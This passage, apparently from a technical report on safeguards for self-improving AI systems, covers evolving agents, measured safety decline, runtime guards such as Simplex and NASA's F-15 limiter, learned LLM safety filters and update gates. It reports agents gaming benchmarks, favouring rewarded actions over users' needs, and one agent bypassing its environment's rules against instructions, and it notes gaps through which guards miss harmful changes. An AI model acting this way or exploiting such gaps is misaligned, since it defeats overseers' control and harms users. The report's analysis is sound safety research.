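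Weyns and Andersson call the design partly speculative, report no implementation and list several unsolved problems. Practical systems often lack information about the boundaries of their own domain. The managed and managing systems would also have to evolve together, and synchronising this is hard. Weyns and Andersson suggest starting in a closed setting, where the components are known, then moving to shared and eventually open ones.

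Another difficulty is that, unless people have specified a new target, the system responds to an unexpected condition by taking its target from the data sheet of the component it picks. If interference reaches −35 dB, for example, and the engine finds a module rated down to −40 dB, that rating becomes the target. The module is then partly judged against its own rating, although people still set the packet-loss limit and the sandbox can test whether the module meets it. But the sandbox has to reproduce conditions that nobody expected, and the module's maker has decided how far the new region extends.

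A data sheet also can't help if what people want changes unexpectedly. If tenants start to object to motes that detect who is in a room, no component's specification will supply the new target. Without a target, the engine has no way to determine which measurements pass, however many it collects, or when to stop evolving, because it stops when the target is met.

### Agents that evolve by benchmark score

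The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding system mentioned earlier, uses a score where Weyns and Andersson use a target. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The Darwin version drops the proof and relies on tests. In each round it

1. samples a parent from its archive of agent variants,
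2. has the parent edit its own source code, typically after examining a task it failed,
3. tests the resulting child on coding tasks, and
4. adds the child and its test results to the archive.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) builds on this loop, mainly by giving the editing agent more evidence. The agent sees either its own records on several tasks or the record of an agent from another branch of the archive that tried the same task. With this method, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from solving 50.8% of the tasks in Polyglot, a coding benchmark, to 93.3%. Only the code around the model changed, not its weights. Moving the evolved code to a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave 96.9%. So self-editing can produce large gains, and at least some of them transfer between models.

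Liu and colleagues define the utility of an agent a as

U(a) = E[r(a, τ)],

the average over tasks τ of a result r that is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Compared with a set of working points, this leaves out a lot. It contains no range of conditions outside the benchmark. It gives the same 1 to a clean solution and to one that deleted somebody's files along the way, provided that both pass the tests. It doesn't cover requests that the agent should refuse, and it has no natural stopping point, since a higher score is always better. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine also reported an agent that raised its score without making the improvement they wanted.

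A benchmark gives engineers only a limited target to test against. Chen and colleagues likewise separate an update's usefulness, which a score can estimate, from the authority to keep and reuse it, which needs its own evidence. They add that even a separate safety condition covers only the controls written into it. They present neglecting such constraints as one possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

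### Measurements of safety decline

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens to requirements that the score leaves out. It defines misevolution as self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful results, and it separately tests changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

Two of the experiments use the same safety test, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it the malicious requests with those strategies in its context. In the workflow experiment, a search procedure called AFlow ran for 20 rounds to find the sequence of steps with which a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored best on programming exercises. The last column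 of the table shows the effect of adding a short caution to the prompt. The memory agent was told to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and the workflow agent was told to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

| Change | Measure | Before | After evolving | With caution added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
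| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result has a fairly simple explanation. The winning workflow makes three independent attempts and picks one. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step tends to choose the more detailed answer, which for a malicious request can mean working malware over a harmless simulation. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time, the three attempts are independent, and the workflow picks a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals. It would then refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the requests, close to the 5.6% in the table. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts by one model at the same request are not really independent. Still, the calculation shows how a step that looks harmless and helps with programming can remove most of the refusals. This workflow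 was also not very safe to begin with.

Shao and colleagues ran another memory experiment, covering customer service, sales, medicine and finance. They wrote 40 cases, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new query, and tested seven leading models of the time on them. With the history, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback over what the user needed in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the history, no model gave an unsafe answer. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the 60% figure does not measure how often real use produces misleading ones.

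They also ran a service agent for 100 simulated rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. This is a single simulated run, but it suggests that monitoring such an agent for a gradual trend may give no warning of a sudden decline.

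Changing the model's weights produced a more gradual decline in safety. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after several kinds of self-training, including Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. Every model trained on its own data became less safe on the tests they used. When they repeated Absolute Zero training for 200 steps, measuring safety every ten, the share of safe answers trended downward. Another agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites after it trained on tasks chosen to match its weaknesses. These declines occurred even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Some of the starting models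 were base models, which usually haven't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests as chatbots are, so their results are weaker evidence about the loss of safety training.

The tool experiments found serious failures but had no earlier, safer state for comparison, so they show that agents add unsafe tools, not that adding tools makes agents less safe than they were. In 25 cases, an agent could create a tool for a harmless task and then got a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool was vulnerable or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful model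 refused 7.28% of them. An explicit instruction to assess safety first raised this to 69.0%.

Later studies provide less evidence. Chen and colleagues cite further work in which experience from harmless tasks made web-browsing and embodied agents less safe. They also find that few studies check whether a repair still holds once the agent resumes learning.

In Weyns and Andersson's terms, the memory and workflow agents lost part of their old domain while people were measuring only the new one. Writing "refuses requests for malware" into the evolution target would have exposed this loss, since a standard test for such refusals already existed. The refund heuristic would have been harder to expose, because someone would have had to think of it first.

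### The utility-learning tension

The refund agent learned a bad lesson from little evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) argues that self-modification can lead to a more general problem, which it calls the utility-learning tension. An agent may accept changes because they raise its utility now, even though they weaken the conditions under which it can learn reliably from limited data.

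The argument depends on how flexible the learner is. Suppose an agent sorts numbers into "allowed" and "forbidden" by the sign of a polynomial, and people have corrected it on 20 different numbers. If the polynomial must be a straight line, fitting all 20 corrections tells us a good deal about how the agent will treat a 21st number. If it can have degree 19, it can match any pattern of labels on those 20 numbers, so satisfying every correction tells us little about how the agent will treat other numbers.

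The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For signs of polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues call a class learnable if, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, there is a sample size m that works for every possible distribution of data. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error after m examples is within ε of that of the best function in the class.

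A self-modifying agent doesn't stay in one class. Wang and colleagues therefore take every class the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes, and combine all the functions in them into one set, G. Their first theorem is that this set is learnable if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

Both directions follow from classical results. If the VC dimension is at most K, a sample of roughly (K + log(1/δ))/ε² examples is enough. If it is infinite, no sample size works for every distribution. Wang and colleagues apply these results to all versions of the agent taken together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a class with just one function has a VC dimension of zero, yet a collection of many such classes can produce every possible labelling.

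In a second result, the agent's VC dimension does grow without limit. The result assumes that some available edit always raises the VC dimension by at least one without worsening the fit to current data, and that the agent's utility explicitly rewards a higher VC dimension. The agent therefore keeps accepting such edits, and after t edits its VC dimension is at least t higher than at the start. It would be odd to build this reward into a real agent. Wang and colleagues respond that an agent's VC dimension can also grow without limit in the absence of the reward if nothing caps it, which is true, but the result doesn't show that it will grow that way without the reward.

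Under one proposed remedy, the agent accepts an edit only if it passes two tests. The new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by a set margin, and the set of functions it can learn must lie inside a family of limited capacity that people fixed beforehand. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ, which limits the number of accepted edits. If the error starts at 30%, the best function in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten edits. The guarantee holds only if the agent can't loosen the tests.

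In a follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to safety. They argue that an agent whose capacity grows far beyond the amount of corrective feedback it gets can absorb each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. It would look compliant on familiar tests but still be hard to correct. They propose judging a self-modifying agent by whether people can still teach it after it has changed itself, as well as by how it behaves now. They support this with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have validated their list of failure types on deployed systems.

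### Whether the assumptions fit real agents

The theorem assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution. This poorly describes an agent in use, whose actions affect what it sees next and whose users change their requests in response. The theorem also treats one kind of change at a time, though it extends to several if someone can bound them jointly. Wang and colleagues say that their guarantees are a baseline and that other kinds of data would need different mathematics.

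A bigger problem with using the theorem against real systems is that none of them has an infinite VC dimension. A system with N bits of state can implement at most 2ᴺ different functions, so its VC dimension is at most N, and every physical computer satisfies the theorem's condition. If a model has 27 billion weights, like the one Fan and colleagues let edit itself, and each weight takes 16 bits, its VC dimension is at most 432 billion. For a VC dimension that large, the formula above would require roughly 40 trillion examples to guarantee an error within 0.1 of the best. The guarantee therefore holds in theory, but nobody could collect that many corrections.

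Ordinary neural networks have the same problem, yet they often learn well from far less data than these bounds demand, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem identifies when a worst-case guarantee is impossible, but learning can still succeed in those cases. Corrections to a self-modifying agent may therefore generalise, though nobody can promise this on the basis of capacity alone.

The theorem also doesn't explain the safety decline that Shao and colleagues measured. Training the weights of a fixed architecture doesn't enlarge the model's function class, yet the self-trained models became less safe. In the framework of Wang and colleagues, adding retrieval memory or tools does enlarge the class. The 2026 paper has a similar gap. It also warns about agents that shrink the set of things they can represent until they can no longer grasp a concept such as consent. A smaller class is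 easier to learn in the theorem's sense, so the agent would reliably find the best of the remaining functions, even if none of them is acceptable.

So a limit on capacity can't replace a description of what the agent should keep doing. For the sensor network, people can write that description as a region on a chart. For an agent that talks to customers and writes code, they can write parts of it, such as refusing to produce malware or never issuing a refund above a set amount. A rule like the refund limit has the advantage that a simple program can enforce it when the agent acts, however the agent has changed.

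## Runtime guards with a trusted fallback

To enforce limits on a machine, control engineers pair a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple component that can overrule it. This runtime guard can work without anyone knowing what the controller has learned, but it must step in early enough to prevent harm and have a safe action to switch to.

### The Simplex architecture

In Simplex, the best-known design, an untrusted controller runs the machine. This controller can be of any kind, including a neural network that keeps learning. The fallback is a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. In every control cycle, a switch checks the machine's state and selects which controller acts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that puts most of the verification effort into the fallback and the switch, so that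 engineers can certify a system whose main controller could never pass current standards by itself.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it can no longer brake in time. The switch therefore has to act before the system leaves the recoverable states. Because it checks the state only once per cycle, it also needs a margin for how far the system can move between checks.

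Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at v = 20 m/s. Its brakes slow it at B = 5 m/s², the guard checks every T = 0.1 s, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to A = 3 m/s² between checks. Stopping from 20 m/s takes v²/(2B) = 40 m, but the guard must brake earlier than that because it can't intervene between checks. If it lets the controller act at just over 40 m, the car may cover 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. The car then needs 41.2 m to stop but has only 38 m, so it hits the obstacle at almost 6 m/s.

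The guard should let the controller act only if the remaining distance d satisfies

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) = 2 + 0.015 + 41.209 ≈ 43.2 m.

The first two terms are the distance the car can cover in one cycle, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The guard brakes below 43.2 m. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition for a train that must stop before a set point on the track.

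The condition works for any learned controller. A state is recoverable if the remaining distance is at least the car's stopping distance, v²/(2B). Suppose the car starts a cycle in a recoverable state. If the guard brakes, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the next state is also recoverable. The guard lets the controller act only if the next state would be recoverable even after maximum acceleration, and any other command leaves more room. The same reasoning then applies to each later cycle.

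This argument depends only on the braking and acceleration limits and the length of a cycle, so the proof would still hold if someone retrained the controller between two cycles or replaced it with a random number generator. *S3A* (2012), a paper on a security-oriented version of Simplex, makes the same claim for controllers that are upgraded, faulty or infected with malware. For an AI that keeps learning, this is a big advantage over the model checking described earlier, because nobody has to list the possible updates or verify each one.

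### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 4 m/s². The car then needs 53.5 m to stop, and a guard set to 43.2 m can let it hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn more generally that although Simplex handles software failures well, a physical failure can change the machine so much that the original fallback no longer works.

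One response is to check the model as well as the controller. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses two monitors. The controller monitor tests whether the proof allows a proposed action, and the model monitor tests whether the observed change of state is consistent with the model. In the car, full braking for one cycle should reduce speed by 0.5 m/s. If it reduces speed by only 0.4 m/s, the model is wrong. But the guard may not detect this until it actually needs to brake, when the extra 10 m is no longer available. Testing the brakes occasionally on a clear road would help.

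Fulton and Platzer (2018) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that the safety guarantee still holds as the agent learns, provided it chooses among verified actions and the world behaves as modelled. When the world departs from the model, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn its way back to conditions the model covers. This recovery behaviour is sensible, but the original proof doesn't cover it.

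*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switch execute correctly in every cycle, so a crash of the underlying operating system voids it. *S3A* describes a system-level version of Simplex that puts the fallback and the switch on a separate chip. Protecting a guard from an AI that can edit the guard's code is harder, and is discussed later with self-written verifiers.

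Engineers don't always have to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. So the fallback could also be a learned component, but safety would then depend on the runtime checks correctly predicting where a command will take the aircraft.

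### NASA's learning F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested online learning with a runtime guard in a piloted aircraft, a heavily modified F-15. Its Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. In *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, Burken and Larson (2009) present the system as a way to reduce the skill and luck a crew needs to survive. They also note that adaptive flight control dates from the 1950s and that research on it declined after an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed.

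Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain what the network did. The pilot's commands pass through a reference model, which specifies how the aircraft ought to roll, pitch and yaw in response. A conventional controller then calculates the movements of the control surfaces that should produce this response, and corrects for the remaining error. The neural network adds a further correction,

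U = WᵀB,

where B is a fixed set of combinations of sensor readings and commands, and W holds the network's weights. The weights change in flight. The larger the difference between the response the pilot should get and the one the aircraft gives, the faster they move, and an additional term restrains their growth. So the network's structure, its inputs and its learning rule all stayed fixed. Only the weights adapted, and their only effect was on one correction signal for each of the three axes.

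During flight, the team used software to simulate two kinds of damage. One locked a stabilator, a movable surface at the tail, and the other changed how the canards responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

The network ran on a single computer with no backup, while the ordinary flight controls ran on four. The team therefore assumed that the network's signal could go "hard over" at any moment, commanding a sudden, sustained and extreme movement of a control surface, for any reason, such as faulty learning or a broken chip. The pilot required that disengaging the network never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, relative to steady flight. The team also limited loads to 80% of the airframe's design load.

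The first guard monitored speed, altitude, angles, rotation rates and accelerations, and handed control back to the conventional control laws when any of them left a set range. In a simulated pitch-up failure, it disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. This repeated the 40-metre mistake, because the guard switched when the aircraft reached a limit and left no margin for what would happen next. In a simulated roll failure, the guard never triggered, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

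The replacement, which the team called a floating limiter, monitors the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response to them. It places a moving window around each command. Inside the window, the network can command changes as fast as the control surfaces can move. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction reaches its edge. The limiter then caps how fast the command can change and signals the network to stop learning. If this continues for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter switches control to the conventional laws. In the same simulated pitch failure, the aircraft peaked at about 2.3 g with this limiter.

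Larson and colleagues then simulated the failure at every half second of each manoeuvre they planned to fly, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case, loads on the forward fuselage passed 200% of the design limit without the limiter but stayed well below 80% with it. The team didn't fly any test condition that went over 80% with the limiter on unless further analysis with recorded pilot inputs brought the load back down.

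In the largest simulated failures, the limiter also sometimes disengaged the network too soon, within a few time steps, just when the aircraft had most to gain from adaptation. The team gave it three settings: a tight one before a failure, another while the network adjusts to the failure, and a third once things have settled. They could do this because they triggered the failures themselves and knew when each happened.

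When a stabilator was locked 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre in flight, the aircraft behaved much as the simulator had predicted. This matters because nearly all the evidence about extreme failures came from the simulator. Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter shut the network out 14 times, but don't say in how many flights or how many of these were false alarms. The published results support the guard and the simulator more than they support the benefit of the learning itself.

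The project also tried to prove that the learning was stable, using Lyapunov's method, a standard technique. Larson and colleagues cite such a proof, which shows that the tracking error and the weights stay within some bound. Burken and Larson call the project's attempt to use these methods for verification "not conclusive", and say that the assurance came from limiting the size of the network's signals. Both can be true, because a bound can exist and still be too loose to protect an airframe. In one piloted simulator test, four of the yaw weights grew throughout the run, though they stayed small and caused no serious disturbance.

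#### The confidence measure

NASA researchers also built a tool that estimates how far to trust the network at each moment. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann use Bayesian statistics to compute an error bar around the network's output. If errors follow a normal distribution, the correct value should lie inside the bar with 95% probability, given the training history and current weights.

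In their simulations, the bar was narrow in ordinary flight and much wider after a control surface jammed. In a case close to the limit of stability, the output oscillated widely and confidence was very low. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues found a similar pattern in NASA's F-15 simulator, where the bar widened sharply after a canard failure, then narrowed with later pilot commands as the network learned to compensate.

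A pilot can use this to see how far the network has adapted, but it would be a poor basis for switching the network off. Confidence is lowest right after a failure, so a guard that cut off the network whenever the bar was wide would stop it from learning to handle the failure. The floating limiter avoided this problem because it checked the network's commands without regard to its confidence.

The F-15's fallback could be trusted because its conventional control laws were designed for an intact aircraft, and the aircraft was intact. Software had imposed the damage. On a truly damaged aircraft, the conventional laws may no longer work, which is the situation Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha describe. Learning is most valuable where the fallback is weakest, and better engineering of the switch doesn't remove this tension.

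### Checking whether conditions are familiar

The F-15's limiter checked commands, but some hazards don't show up in a command. If a camera system misses a pedestrian in fog, the steering commands will look normal because they suit an empty road.

MoDALAS, a framework that Michael Langford and colleagues presented in 2021, checks whether a learned component is working in conditions like those in which engineers validated it. In this report's terms, it monitors the component's operational design domain. While running, the system uses a model of its goals to assess whether the component can be expected to meet them in the current surroundings, and adapts if it can't. For example, a vehicle might slow down or rely on a different sensor.

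The approach assumes that the component has not changed since engineers validated it. If a detector's weights change, the record of where it works describes the old version, and the new one may no longer work well in light rain because of catastrophic forgetting. MoDALAS-style checks could therefore be used with a learning component only if someone repeats the validation after each update. The braking guard's proof does not depend on the controller's abilities, so it still holds when the controller changes.

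### A safety layer that learns, for language models

Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, applies the MAPE-K loop to a chatbot. The language model is the managed system. The managing system is a safety layer around it, and it works as follows:

1. A filter called the Warden compares each request with its current rules and blocks any that match.
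2. If the request passes, the language model writes an answer.
3. The Adjudicator, which is another language model (GPT-4o), reads the request and the answer before the user sees anything. If it finds the answer harmful, it withholds it.
4. A third language model then writes a new rule for the Warden, so that similar requests will fail at the first step.

The Adjudicator monitors and analyses, the rule-writer plans, the Warden executes, and the stored rules are the shared knowledge. A person can look through the rules on a dashboard and switch any of them off.

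A rule is either a text pattern or a measure of similarity to an earlier harmful request. For example, after a request about teaching children to use firearms, the system wrote a pattern that matches "teach", "instruct" or "show", followed closely by "children" or "kids", and then by "firearm", "gun" or "weapon". That pattern would also match "How do I teach my kids that guns are dangerous?"

Slater tested the system on 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, using a Mistral model without safety training. He ran five trials, each starting with no rules.

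| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, a fixed safety classifier | 7.88% | 43.08% |
| Slater's system, average of five trials | 0.27% | 4.38% |

The 0.27% is about 7 successes in 2,600 attempts. On average the system wrote 240 rules per trial, and the Warden stopped 278 of the 520 requests before they reached the model. In another test, Slater let the system learn from half of the requests, then froze its rules and ran the other half. The Warden stopped 178 of the 260 new requests, the Adjudicator caught 81, and one got through.

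These are good numbers, but the learning isn't the main reason for them. As Slater points out, the success rate would stay low with the Warden switched off, because the Adjudicator catches nearly everything. The learned rules save time, since the Warden takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the Adjudicator takes about a second and needs a call to an outside service. The rest of the system depends on the Adjudicator, which is a fixed judge that doesn't learn.

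Slater tested that judge on 200 harmful and 200 harmless exchanges. It missed none of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the harmless ones. With no misses in 200, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Slater measured the 4.38% by running the learned rules over harmless requests, so if the Adjudicator's own false alarms add to it, users would see more refusals than the table suggests. Every attack in the collection is a single, direct request, so Slater did not test attacks spread over several messages, disguised requests, or instructions hidden in a document.

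The design has the same structure as Simplex, with an untrusted model, a switch and a fallback, which here is a refusal. Engineers verify the switch in Simplex, whereas here it is a large neural network that has passed a test of 400 examples. As in Simplex, the switch does not depend on what is being guarded. Slater put the same layer, unchanged, around three other models, and it caught at least 99.3% of the harmful requests each of them would have answered. Updating the guarded model should therefore matter no more than replacing it with another, as long as the harm is still visible in the text.

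### When the guard itself learns

Slater's guard can learn rules that block requests but not rules that let requests bypass the Adjudicator, so a bad rule makes the system less useful without making its answers more harmful. This kind of learning is fairly safe, but rules accumulate and nothing removes them. Slater also points out that an attacker could provoke overly broad rules until the system refuses ordinary users.

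Slater's suggestions for reducing delay could easily remove this safety. Every harmless request waits about a second for the Adjudicator, and one suggestion is to call it only when the Warden is unsure. The learned rules would then determine which requests skip the Adjudicator, and in the test with frozen rules, 82 of 260 harmful requests got past the Warden.

Feng and colleagues instead let a guard become more permissive as it learns. Suppose engineers are sure only that a car's brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². The guard then has to start braking at 53.5 m. If measurements during driving show that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the guard can wait until 43.2 m, so the learned controller can act freely for about ten more metres. In their train examples, the guard estimates unknowns such as how strongly the train responds to a command or how steep the track is.

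This stays safe because new knowledge can only enlarge the set of states the guard classifies as safe, so learning never leaves the train in a state that the guard now classifies as unsafe. Safety also requires an expert to prove, before the system runs, that the rule for turning noisy measurements into limits is statistically sound. The guarantee is probabilistic, since a run of unlucky measurements can still produce wrong limits, and it depends on assumptions about what is being measured. The first example assumes that the train's response to commands is unknown but constant. If the brakes fade as they heat up, measurements from the start of the journey will overstate the braking power available by the end.

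Nothing comparable exists for a guard that judges language. Safely relaxing the rule about guns and children would require a proof that the newly permitted requests are harmless, and such a proof would need a mathematical model of harm, which doesn't exist. A person can still approve the change, or a test can support it, but these give weaker assurance than the train has.

### Guarding a general-purpose software agent

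A runtime guard works only if people can specify the hazard, the guard can detect it in time, and the fallback is safe from whatever state the system is in. The braking car meets these conditions. A general-purpose agent, which might both edit code and answer customers, meets them for some actions but not others.

| Action | Can a guard recognise the harm in time? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|
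| Deleting files outside the working directory | Mostly, from the file path | Yes, refuse |
| Issuing a refund above a limit | Yes, from the amount | Yes, pass it to a person |
| Moving customer records to a new database | Sometimes | Stopping halfway may split the records |
| Advising someone about symptoms | Often not | Usually, refer them to a doctor |

A car keeps moving while the guard checks an action, but a software agent usually waits for the result of one action before it takes the next. The guard can therefore hold an agent's action for a second or an hour without needing a margin of 43 metres. However, in the customer-records case, there may be no moment when stopping the agent is harmless. If the agent has switched off the old database and filled only half of the new one, stopping it causes an outage. Engineers can make some tasks all-or-nothing, so that an interrupted job leaves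 no trace, and they can sometimes return to an earlier version of the agent or its data, but neither method can undo an email that has already been sent.

The medical case has the opposite problem. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, Gemini reassured the patient who had been shot. A guard would have had a good fallback, which was to tell the patient to call an ambulance, but it would have needed something close to medical judgement to recognise that the reassuring answer was dangerous.

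### Runtime assurance contracts

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a guard designed for agents, which he calls a runtime assurance contract. He published it in September and corrected it in October. A contract sets out what the agent may do, which component may do which task, who reviews decisions, what the system must record, and a set of gates. Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown. The agent may act only if its policy has selected the action and

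g₁ = g₂ = … = gₙ = pass.

If any gate fails or returns no result, the agent must retry, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop. In one of Zabolotnii's examples, an agent prepares an order for medication. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it. The order then goes to a qualified clinician. If the list changes after the clinician approves the order, the approval is no longer valid.

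Zabolotnii makes the most useful addition to Simplex by treating the human reviewer as part of the fallback. Asking a person is safe only if a suitable person is free before the deadline, so the contract checks the length of the review queue before relying on one. If nobody can review the action in time, the agent waits or stops, and the system never approves the action by default. Under another rule, a learned component may supply evidence but may not authorise a consequential action or change the limits of its own authority. By that standard, approval from Slater's Adjudicator would count as evidence but wouldn't be enough to authorise such an action.

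A common alternative to the contract adds up weighted risk scores and blocks an action when the total reaches a threshold. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, which Zabolotnii takes from a vendor's published example, an action that triggers only one detector scores at most 0.45 and goes ahead. In his tests on coding agents, this rule let through 56 of the 63 file changes it should have blocked, while strict gates blocked all 63. But he proves that, for yes-or-no detectors, the two rules always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. The gates' advantage is that nobody can configure them to let a good score on one count make up for a failure on another.

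In a second test, Zabolotnii had a language model from a different vendor write 124 new cases without seeing his gates or his earlier cases. The gates let through 35 of the 79 harmful changes. Excluding cases that his detectors were never meant to catch and two that resulted from a flaw in the test setup, they missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter. The misses included passwords spread over several lines and new ways to switch off a project's tests. A score that combined the detectors using well-chosen weights missed exactly the same cases. Zabolotnii writes that no rule for combining detectors can make up for a missing one. One of the 16 misses was a file path written in unusual characters, so the "mostly" in the file-deletion row of the table above is warranted even though file paths are about as well defined as any hazard.

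The rest of the evidence is limited too. In a later test with 24 simulated episodes, the contract did no better than an ordinary system given the same rules and the same memory of earlier approvals. All of the cases are synthetic. Zabolotnii says he hasn't shown safety in deployment, and that a guard which stops when in doubt can do harm by delaying care or shutting down a service. The contract requires someone to be responsible for the safe fallback, but it can't guarantee that a safe fallback exists.

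He also recounts an incident reported by the developers of an agent that saved skills between tasks without review. The agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its environment, used it despite instructions not to, and stored the trick as a reusable skill, which later rounds of self-improvement refined.

The learner in the braking example could change its weights freely because it could still only brake or accelerate by up to 3 m/s². With a stronger engine, the 43.2 m figure would be wrong even if the controller hadn't changed. Adding a tool or discovering an interface similarly expands what an agent can do. An agent's weights, notes and habits can keep changing behind a guard, provided that every action still passes through the guard and its detectors can recognise the harm. A new tool requires reassessing the hazards and the fallback before the agent is allowed to use it.

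## Testing each update before it takes effect

An update gate checks an agent each time it changes, whereas a runtime guard checks its individual actions. A person or the agent itself proposes a change and builds the changed version. The gate tests this version and lets it take over only if it passes. Otherwise the current version stays in service, or a fallback replaces it. Software teams have long run tests on every change a programmer submits. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) applies this practice to machine learning and notes that the pass-or-fail result is then inherently probabilistic.

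The gate does the same job as the model checker in ENTRUST, but it does not need a Markov chain because it runs the changed system itself on a sample of cases. How much assurance a pass gives therefore depends on how many cases were run and how closely they resemble real use.

### How many tests an update needs

Suppose an update should fail on fewer than 1% of tasks, and the gate accepts it only if it passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that probability below α, the gate needs

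n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1% and α = 5%, n is 299. An update that fails at least 1% of the time then passes the gate at most 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean that 95% of accepted updates are good. If a system proposes 100 bad updates for every good one, the gate may accept five bad ones along with the good one.

The gate needs far fewer runs than the 18,400 that statistical model checking needs to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point, because the gate only has to rule out high failure rates.

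The risk accumulates over many updates. If each of 100 bad updates has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly get through. To keep the total chance of accepting a bad update at 5%, the simplest remedy is to allow each update a hundredth of that chance, 0.05%, which takes 757 tests per update. The last column of the table covers a system with no planned final update and uses a method explained below.

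| Failure rate to rule out | One update | Each of 100 updates | 100th update of an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 757 | 1,216 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 | 12,210 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 760,000 | about 1.2 million |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

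A gate that allows no failures also rejects many good updates. A version that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 74% chance of passing 299 tests in a row and a 47% chance of passing 757. Allowing one failure in 473 tests gives the same 95% confidence as allowing none in 299, and raises that version's chance of being accepted from 74% to 92%.

### Budgeting error over an endless series

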